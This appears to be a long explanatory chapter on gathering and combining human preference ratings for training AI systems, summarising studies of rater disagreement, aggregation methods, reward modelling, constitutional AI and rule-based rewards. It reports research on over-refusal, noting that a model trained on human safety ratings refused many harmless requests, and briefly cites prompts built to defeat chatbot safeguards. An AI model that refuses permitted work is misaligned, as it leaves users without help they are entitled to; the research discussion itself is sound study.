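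Even so, a small difference between regions can change a verdict. The gap between the Arab countries and the Sinosphere was 0.39 points, a little under a third of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the raters in the Arab countries would call a comment offensive, about 39 percent of raters in the Sinosphere would do so, and most would find it acceptable.

A written definition reduced the differences only slightly. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and their ratings still differed significantly by region. The definition mentioned "strongly impolite" and "vulgar" expressions, so participants still had to judge for themselves what was impolite.

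Raters' norms can also end up in products used elsewhere. Davani and colleagues compared the ratings they collected with the scores of Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest this may be because companies recruit many crowdworkers in the Global South. If so, those workers followed instructions less closely than Miceli and Posada's findings would suggest, or their instructions left more to their own judgment.

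For questions like the one about the father, a company could recruit people in each country who disagree about what children owe their parents, instead of filling a quota for each nationality. It would have to ask about their values after hiring and store the answers separately from their names, because a job application that asks about family duty or religion could easily become another way to exclude people.

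### Mistakes, vague rules and different values

After collecting ratings, the company has to work out why its raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple (2026) distinguish three causes, each of which needs a different remedy: operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism.

| Cause | Example from the father's case | Remedy |
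|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The rater judges the user's wish to leave, not the model's answer | Better training and quality checks |
| Vague rule | The guideline doesn't explain whether living alone puts the father "in danger" | Clearer wording |
| Different values | Raters understand the task but disagree about what a child owes a parent | A deliberate decision about how to represent both views |

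The wrong remedy for rater disagreement can make things worse. If a company retrains raters who hold different values, they may learn to give the expected answer without changing their minds. Rewriting a clear rule because a few raters skipped it makes the guidelines longer for everyone, which may lead more raters to skip parts of them.

The second and third causes also overlap. In an early version of its constitution, Anthropic asked for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A writer could clarify the phrase only by choosing somebody's idea of brotherhood. Similarly, a company that defines "in danger" to exclude most elderly people living alone clarifies its rule but also takes a position on what those people are owed.

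Companies could ask raters to explain their choices, but this takes time, and psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each rater's rules from the labels the rater has already given. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. It takes four steps:

1. Make a list of features that might matter for safety. For conversations, this includes what the user and the chatbot each do, such as "model: asks a follow-up question".
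2. Have a language model record which features each conversation contains. The features are meant to be factual, so the list can include a mention of a weapon but not a *harmful* mention of a weapon.
3. For each rater, find a short set of rules that reproduces that rater's labels as well as possible. A rule might be "false claim presented as true AND model changes the subject". If any rule applies, the conversation counts as unsafe. Otherwise it counts as safe.
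4. Compare the rules of two raters, or of one rater and the gold labels, and look at the rules that only one of them has.

To test the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules fitted to the first copy correctly relied on drugs, and those fitted to the second relied on weapons. Across five AI judges, the fitted rules matched between 71 and 83 percent of the labels, which accounts for most of a judge's behavior but leaves a good deal unexplained.

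### What Apple found in the DICES ratings

The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES, a safety dataset that Google researchers released in 2023. They used a subset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. The same 123 people, all in the United States, rated every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings. Safety experts supplied gold labels. Most preference data has one to a few ratings per item, so this subset shows disagreement in unusual detail, though it can't show differences between countries.

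Individual raters differed from the experts in three ways. Some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some also objected to friendly follow-up questions, which might invite the user to continue with a harmful topic.

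The experts had labeled all of these replies safe. But the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject or asking a follow-up question was acceptable, so the raters who objected had a reasonable case. A company that used the experts' labels as a test would have failed all of these raters, though only those who judged the user had made a mistake.

Safety ratings also differed by raters' age and education. In one conversation, a user argued that the earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with a high school education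 or less called it safe.

To check that such rules were not just chance results of the fitting, the researchers took conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how often only the first group's distinctive rules applied. The rules tended to apply to conversations on which the groups disagreed. The researchers do not claim that age or education causes the difference, and they warn against using a group's rules to predict what any one member thinks.

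A majority vote removes most of this information. The researchers compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority label. Most groups had some rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe, and a model trained on the majority label would never learn about those objections. The rules of women, white raters, college graduates and the youngest raters differed less from the majority's because each was the largest group in its category.

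Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags anything that any group considers harmful. This protects people whose objections the majority ignored, but it can only make the model stricter, so it doesn't help raters who think the majority is already too strict. On the father's question, one group might flag answer A for abandoning a parent and another might flag answer B for pressuring the user, and the combined model would flag both.

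### Measuring discretion

Raters also have to decide what to do when a guideline's principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* offers a way to measure how they do it. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favored, if either. This sorts pairs of answers into three kinds:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
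- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

A rater needs discretion only in cases of conflict or indifference. In the father's case, a principle about autonomy might favor A and one about caring for the vulnerable might favor B, so the pair is a conflict. The researchers then examined the human ratings in two public datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, and the harmlessness part of the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 percent of the pairs.

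| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrariness | How often raters choose against a consensus | 28.9% for Anthropic's data, 14.4% for Peking's |
| Supremacy | How often raters side with one principle when it conflicts with another | No principle always won or always lost in Anthropic's data |
| Priority | A weight for each principle, fitted to these wins and losses | In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, and being helpful and protecting free speech ranked low |
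| Discrepancy | The share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite order | 14% to 21% between human raters and the reward models that the researchers trained |

The priority weights use the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry scores. If raters side with autonomy in 60 of 80 conflicts with duty, autonomy's supremacy over duty is 75 percent. Based on that result alone, its weight would exceed duty's by the natural logarithm of 60/20, or about 1.10. A company could compare these weights with the order of priority in its guideline to see whether raters were following it.

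The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, with exceptions. One reward model gave far less weight to respecting non-Western views than the raters did. Language models trained with these reward models differed much more from the raters, with discrepancies of 44 and 71 percent on Anthropic's data. A company that measured only its raters' priorities would have missed these differences.

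"Arbitrariness" is too harsh a name for the first measure. The researchers took their principles from a later project on public input into AI rules, so the raters had never seen them. A rater who chose B out of respect for parents would count as arbitrary if the list had no principle about parents. GPT-4o's judgments may also be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that even "reject cruelty" takes discretion to apply. The 28.9 percent is better understood as the share of clear cases in which Anthropic's raters chose a different response from the one GPT-4o judged better under this particular list. A high figure is unsurprising because Anthropic gave its raters loose instructions.

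### Ratings with no settled view behind them

These methods assume that each rating expresses something the rater thinks. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behavior in the two datasets they used for their finding on harm verdicts. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers interpret the first participant's scores as a sign of no real preference, and the second's as a sign of a preference made up on the spot,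 since a neutral reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

In PluriHarms, participants rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning in different words, a participant's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

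Random errors would mostly cancel out, but the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters therefore made the data stricter, which flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the gap may be an artifact, because someone who gives almost every dangerous prompt 100 will automatically count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

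A company can't avoid inconsistent answers by screening applicants, since raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of it, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. The researchers suggest repeating a small sample of items, sometimes reworded or with the answers in the opposite order. Letting raters record that they have no view would also help, since adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

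Repeating items to check a rater's consistency can miss cultural differences in how raters understand a term. A rater who always takes "autonomy" to mean freedom to meet one's obligations will choose B every time and pass every consistency check. Only talking with the rater, or comparing how different groups respond to the same items, would reveal that this person is applying a different concept.

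### Psychiatrists who could not agree

Experts with settled views can disagree just as much. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three US-trained psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. After practicing together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric to score eight qualities from 1 to 5.

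The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. The results ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system). The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention disorders.

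Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a coherent approach. The first mainly asked whether a response could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since somebody who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat. The third stressed that a response suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another. A chatbot can't know who the user is or what help they can reach, so this psychiatrist wanted it to state plainly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for boundaries. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first scored 4.

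Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice or discussion wouldn't have resolved this, because someone would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That is only partly convincing for boundaries. Adding a sentence to the rubric, such as "give 4 or 5 only if the response says that it comes from an AI", would probably have brought the scores much closer. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether that rule belonged there, but the company can settle that dispute openly instead of leaving it to whichever psychiatrist it happened to hire.

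The study has only three raters, and none rated the same response twice, so nobody knows how consistent each was. Agreement can also be low when most responses are of similar quality, because raters have little real difference to detect. Still, the study shows that professional training doesn't guarantee a common standard, even within one country. The researchers recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating, and that companies store that statement with the scores. They also want the system to act more cautiously, or a person to review the case, when raters strongly disagree.

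### Asking raters where their judgments come from

Ordinary raters can explain their standpoint too. In "reflexive annotating", raters record which parts of their background influenced a judgment. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers in *Label from Somewhere*. The crowdworkers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with aspects of their identity such as gender, class or native language, and explained the connection. Five of them later gave interviews.

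The explanations contained information that a demographic form would not have recorded. One Black woman drew on her gender when judging the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when judging the beauty product. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Several participants said that lacking certain experiences, such as living with a disability, limited their judgment.

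The method is slow and can be unpleasant. Participants took 32 minutes on average, including the introductory exercises, to judge two short texts. At £9 an hour, that is about £2.40 per text. Some recalled painful experiences or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote only a word or two. Detailed personal information can identify someone even without a name. The sample was small and mostly English-speaking, and the researchers didn't test whether the explanations would improve a trained model.

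Another problem, given the findings from Venezuela and Argentina, is that raters who depend on a client may write the explanation they expect the client to like. Reflexive annotating therefore seems best suited to a few contested questions, with voluntary participation and pay that doesn't depend on what raters reveal. For the father's question, it could distinguish a rater who chose B after caring for a parent from one who chose B because it sounded kinder.

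### Working through a split over the father

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the father, and 58 choose A and 42 choose B. From a follow-up question, the company learns that ten of them, three who chose A and seven who chose B, judged the user's decision instead of the model's answer. The company retrains those ten raters and sets their ratings aside, leaving 55 for A and 35 for B.

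Two weeks later, the company shows the pair again in the opposite order. Fifteen people switch, ten from A and five from B. They may have no settled view, or they may see the merits of both answers, so the company records them as undecided. The count is now 45 to 30.

The company then asks the remaining raters which part of the guideline they relied on. Twelve of those who chose B cite the edge case about danger, because they assumed a father who can no longer live alone would be at serious risk. The company revises the rule so that it applies only when no one else is available to help, and adds to the prompt that a daughter lives next door. Nine of the twelve switch to A, making the count 54 to 21.

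The company should record that the last change came partly from its own decision about what counts as danger. The 21 people who still choose B have understood the task, given the same answer twice and seen the revised rule, so more training or clearer wording is unlikely to change their minds. If the company dismisses them for failing a gold label, it will lose its only record that more than a quarter of its settled raters think the father should come first.

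## Combining ratings into one reward

A company that keeps those 21 raters still has to train on their choices along with everyone else's. The usual method gives each answer one score for all users, so training produces a single default even where communities differ.

### From two groups to one score

Suppose 80 percent of raters in group X prefer answer A to the father's question, but only 30 percent in group Y do. The groups could be two countries, or two sets of people in one country who disagree about what children owe their parents. Three quarters of the company's raters belong to X, perhaps because it was easier to hire there. The share of the whole pool that prefers A is

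0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5%

If every rating counts equally and the reward model can fit this pair exactly, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 0.675/0.325, about 0.73 points.

| Raters behind the data | Share choosing A | A's lead in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Group X only | 80% | 1.39 |
| Three quarters X, one quarter Y | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Half X, half Y | 55% | 0.20 |
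| Group Y only | 30% | -0.85 |
| Three quarters X, majority vote of three | 75% | 1.11 |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that a single reward fits the average of the groups' shares, weighted by how much of the data each group supplied. That average may describe neither group, and here it understates X's preference and reverses Y's.

The last row shows the effect of a common shortcut, in which the company sends each pair to three raters drawn at random from the mixed pool and keeps only the majority's choice. The majority picks A with probability 0.675³ + 3 × 0.675² × 0.325, or about 75 percent, which widens A's lead from 0.73 to 1.11. With a hundred raters per pair, the majority would choose A nearly every time, and Y's view would almost vanish from the data.

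Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule because those who lose one vote may win another on a different issue. That reason is weak here because the reward model applies one result to similar questions, so the same people could lose each time.

The cheapest correction is to weight the ratings. If half the users belong to Y, the company can count each Y rating three times, which gives the same 0.20 lead as an equal pool. But the company has to know who belongs to Y, and the weighting triples the influence of a few careless Y raters. The company also has to decide whose norms ought to count, which it can't do by calculation.

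### How training enlarges the lead

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average of the reward minus the penalty for moving from the starting model. At the best solution, this difference is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer, giving that answer more probability would raise the average. In the notation used earlier, this means

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

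Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives them equally often, and training reaches this solution exactly. With a lead of 0.73 and β of 0.2, the odds of A over B are exp(0.73 / 0.2), or about 39 to 1. So the trained model gives A about 97 percent of the time, although nearly a third of raters preferred B.

If β were 1, the model would give A 67.5 percent of the time, matching the raters. A β of 0.2 raises the raters' odds to the fifth power, so even the equal pool, which preferred A by only 55 to 45, would produce a model that gives A 73 percent of the time. Even if the starting model had given B four times as often as A, the trained model would still give A about 91 percent of the time with the three-quarters-X pool.

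Real models choose among countless answers and training stops short of the exact solution, so these percentages are not predictions for a real product. The direction of the effect is general, however. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to model training, warn that optimization can magnify errors from combining ratings, even when those errors look minor in the reward. Optimization also limits what a company gains by dropping majority votes. In this example, the model answers A 97 percent of the time when trained on the raw ratings and 99.6 percent of the time when trained on majority votes.

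### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward model receives the question and the answer, but not the rater's group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater was, where they lived and which instructions they followed.

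In one hypothetical example, a developer builds a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. The majority have slightly less to read, but poorer students may miss their best chance of paying for college.

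A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. If three people each value A one point more than B, and a fourth values B five points more than A, B has the higher total by two points but loses the vote three to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it collects. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons can supply the missing information under certain conditions, so slightly longer sessions may help more than adding raters.

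With more than two answers, the reward ranks them by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. Suppose the company adds the balanced answer, C, and raters compare each pair equally often. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the answers A, C, B, and 45 rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Majority contests won |
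|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% | 0 |
| C | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% | 1 |

Most raters prefer A to C, but C wins, with a best-fitting score about 0.53 points higher than A's. If the company had first reduced each comparison to a majority vote, A would have won. The Borda count favors answers that few people dislike. That suits the father's question, but it can let bland answers beat distinctive ones.

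It also rewards strategic voting. If the 55 people who prefer A pretend to like C least, C's count falls to 45 percent and A wins. This requires raters to coordinate and know roughly how others will vote, so the risk is greater when a company invites organized groups to contribute than when it hires scattered contractors.

Near-duplicate answers can change the result even if no rater changes their mind. If the model had produced nine nearly identical versions of C, and raters split evenly between them, each version's count would drop to 54.5 percent, just below A's 55. Models often produce many paraphrases of the same advice. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but this requires someone to define resemblance.

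These results assume that each answer can have its own score. In a real reward model, the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when all raters agree.

Companies can reduce hidden context by adding the relevant facts to the prompt. If the Y raters chose B because their towns have no paid carers, a sentence in the prompt about available care would let the reward model learn when each answer fits. This works for differences in circumstances but much less well for differences in values.

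### Keeping the spread of ratings

The right alternative depends on how the company wants the model to handle disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims. A model can present the range of views that people hold, follow whichever perspective it has been given, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. For the father's question, the first aim favors C, and the second favors A or B depending on the user. The third would have the model give A to 67.5 percent of users. That could suit a simulated opinion poll, but a user who wants advice has little reason to accept an answer picked at random from the population's opinions.

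All three aims need data that preserves disagreement between raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, an AAAI-26 paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether preserving this disagreement changes the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five chatbot responses each on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering and answered prompts related to gender. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in roughly 85 percent of cases.

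The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | -0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | -0.229 |
| Majority vote | -0.158 |
| One rating chosen | -0.146 |
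| Only cases of full agreement | -0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping everything gives roughly three times as many ratings, and requiring full agreement discards most of the responses. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both give one label per response, and averaging still did much better. An average uses every rating, whereas three people rating on a five-point scale often produce no majority.

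The method of combining ratings also affected toxicity more than the choice between some groups of raters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping all ratings and majority voting was 0.084. But lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents minorities better. The study covered two wealthy countries and one subject, and a language model scored the results, though it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

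Evidence from classifiers, which label text rather than write it, is less encouraging. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ways of training models to detect sexism in several Arabic dialects. Training on the distribution of ratings brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on texts where raters disagreed, but moved predictions further away where raters agreed, so overall closeness changed little.

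Siththaranjan and colleagues preserve the spread in ratings by having the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter. The developer can also use the low end of the range as the reward, which gives low scores to answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the unsafe response 25.1 percent of the time when comparing responses to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. One version of their method, using the bottom 1 percent of the range, preferred it 13.4 percent of the time. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

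That caution makes sense for questions about bomb-making, but on cultural questions it can let a small group veto, for example, friendly replies to a gay user who asks for dating advice.

Another option is to train several reward models that split between two responses in the same proportion as the raters. With forty equally weighted models, 27 would score A higher and 13 would score B higher, reproducing the 67.5 percent. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this pairwise calibration in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, and they prove that a small set of reward models can come close to the raters' split on average. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general. The method doesn't require the company to sort raters into groups.

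A company could train a separate language model on each reward. It could then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, or let users choose a model. This costs far more than training one model, and estimating well how raters are split requires several ratings per pair of answers.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning records who gave each rating and lets the developer choose whose views decide the outcome. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person who had rated comments in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws people who fit, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict.

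The researchers asked moderators of online communities to compose juries and analyzed sixteen of them. The share of non-White members on the juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that had divided the raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting the chosen jurors' ratings fell from 1.05 to 0.62.

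For the father's question, a jury of nine people from X and three from Y would give A an expected 8.1 votes out of 12, the same 67.5 percent as before. A jury of six from each would give A an expected 6.6 votes, or 55 percent. Someone still has to decide whose norms count, but a jury lets others inspect and change that decision.

The method needs personal data about raters and enough of them in every category. The researchers had to drop about 4 percent of the juries they drew because moderators had asked for combinations of identities that too few raters shared. They tested the method on classifying comments, so its effect on a chatbot trained with the jury's scores is unknown.

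### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

The researchers tested MaxMin by having GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. In one test of the trained language models, the single-reward model's answers beat the starting model's 55 percent of the time by the larger group's standards and 45 percent by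 the smaller group's. MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's 57.5 percent of the time by the larger group's standards and 60 percent by the smaller group's. Simulated raters follow their assigned preferences much more consistently than people do, so sorting real raters into groups would be harder.

Deciding which group is worst off also requires comparing scores between groups, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. For example, suppose A leads by 1.39 in group X, B leads by 0.85 in group Y, and there is no penalty for moving from the starting model. If each group's less-preferred answer counts as zero, the mix that is best for the worst-off group gives A 38 percent of the time. If each group's favorite counts as zero, that mix gives A 62 percent of the time. The ratings fit both choices of zero equally well.

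*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only a weighted average of people's rewards avoids this problem. In the example, that average is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.83. This still favors the majority, so a company that wants to protect the smaller group has to either give that group more weight or justify choosing zero instead.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested a milder approach that adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has matched that group's preferences so far. This gave the fairest results of the methods compared, with competitive overall scores. But the test used one small model, and the groups may have been unusually easy to reconcile on the survey questions used.

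### Training a separate reward for each group

A company could avoid the compromise by keeping a separate reward for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues tried this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using ratings from the PRISM dataset. They started from a general reward model and measured how often it predicted the choices of each country's raters.

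| Reward model | Smaller starting model | Larger starting model |
|---|---|---|
| General, no country data | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of their method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Country data improved the smaller model's accuracy by a few points and the larger one's hardly at all, which fits the earlier finding that ratings vary far more between individuals than between countries. The conversations were in English, and the researchers measured only the reward models' predictions, not the behavior of a chatbot trained with them.

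To keep a country's model from becoming extreme, the method gives less weight to ratings that contradict the general model. At one setting, if the general model scores A 1.39 points above B, a rating for B counts a quarter as much as a rating for A. This reduces the effect of careless ratings, but it also discounts the views that most distinguish the country. Training only on ratings that contradicted the general model was worse, with average accuracy below 50 percent for both starting models.

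Separate rewards also have the same problem as local norms. The company has to know which reward to use for each user, and a user in a Y country may agree with X.

### Replacing the score with a vote

A single score puts the answers in one ranking, even when the raters as a group have no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities.

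Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and trains directly on the predicted result of each comparison. Its goal is a model whose answers win at least half the time against any other model's. In the circular case, that model gives each answer a third of the time.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. The shortfall depends on how strongly people's choices follow the value they place on each answer. When that strength is 10 on the paper's scale, the best possible average can be about five times what Nash learning achieves, and no method can guarantee a smaller gap from one comparison per user. RLHF can do far worse, and its shortfall can grow exponentially when training limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

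Nash learning offers less to minorities. Of the 100 raters who compared A, B and C, 55 preferred A to each alternative. Without a penalty for moving from the starting model, Nash learning would give A every time, while the ordinary reward ranks the compromise, C, highest. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Arrow's conditions don't carry over exactly to RLHF, as the paper concedes, but the example supports its conclusion, because the same honest rankings from the same 100 people would lead the model to give different advice depending on the rule the company chose.

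## Giving the rules to an AI judge

A company can avoid the problem of combining many people's ratings by having one language model do all the rating. This AI judge receives the guideline, the user's question and the answers, and outputs a choice or a score. It costs far less than a group of raters, and changes to the guideline's wording take effect immediately. But a guideline such as "prefer the answer that respects the user's autonomy" is still vague, and its interpretation now depends on the judge's training data.

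### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles and trained a model in two stages. First, the model answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote each answer using one of the principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. Second, a judge model used a principle to pick the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained the model on these preferences as in RLHF. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness. Anthropic later also tried principles drafted by the public.

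The researchers drew the principle for each comparison at random. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a court that might apply traffic law to a cybercrime. If the list had one principle about autonomy and another about caring for the vulnerable, chance could decide which answer won.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that principles worded like "Choose the response that is less harmful" leave the judge to decide what harm is. They wanted detailed control over what a model refuses and in what tone.

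### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues had noticed that language models are more accurate when they answer one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate an answer against a whole policy. Their method, rule-based rewards, therefore splits the policy into small questions:

1. Researchers decide which type of response each kind of request should get. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for example to someone who asks about methods of self-harm, also acknowledges the person's emotional state. With other requests, including requests to classify hateful text, the model should comply.
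2. They write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations. When a hard refusal is due, refusing without judgment is ideal, refusing with judgment is less good, and complying is unacceptable.
3. A grader model reads the conversation and one proposition, and outputs only "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
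4. A formula multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write sets of answers whose correct order they already knew, such as one perfect refusal, two faulty ones and one answer with forbidden content.
5. During reinforcement learning, they add this sum to the score from an ordinary reward model, which they had trained on human ratings of helpfulness.

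The total reward for an answer is

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is a number from the grader and each w is its weight. Some of the φ terms combine several propositions, for example into the probability that the answer is ideal. The formula has 18 to 23 such terms, depending on the type of response.

The method needs little human labor. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, whereas DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for Sparrow.

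Mu and colleagues compared methods using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two percentages, here one for safety and one for usefulness. A model that was always safe but refused 15 percent of harmless requests would score 2 × 100 × 85 / (100 + 85), or about 91.9. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. The two were about equally safe, but the model trained on human ratings refused far more harmless requests. A third model, trained only to be helpful, scored 95.8, so the human ratings produced a worse balance than no safety ratings. This suggests that the result reflects the flaws of one set of ratings as much as it reflects human raters in general.

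The grader's accuracy also depended heavily on its size. The smallest model judged 43.8 percent of the propositions correctly and the largest 93.6 percent, where "correctly" means in agreement with OpenAI's researchers. Agreement is a reasonable test for "contains a short apology", but a weaker one for "judgmental", which the researchers defined as language that criticizes the user's request or values. People from different countries could disagree about whether "have you talked to your father about this?" is a criticism. The grader acts as an extension of the designers, in Coyne's sense, and its accuracy score doesn't measure whether the designers' own reading was particular to their culture.

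### The father's question as propositions

The rule about autonomy could become four propositions. The last three columns give the grader's probability of "yes", using invented numbers. C is again the balanced answer.

| Proposition | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user or the family wants | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Names a way to arrange the father's care | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
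| Recommends a choice before the user has stated a priority | -1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Puts pressure on the user | -1.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
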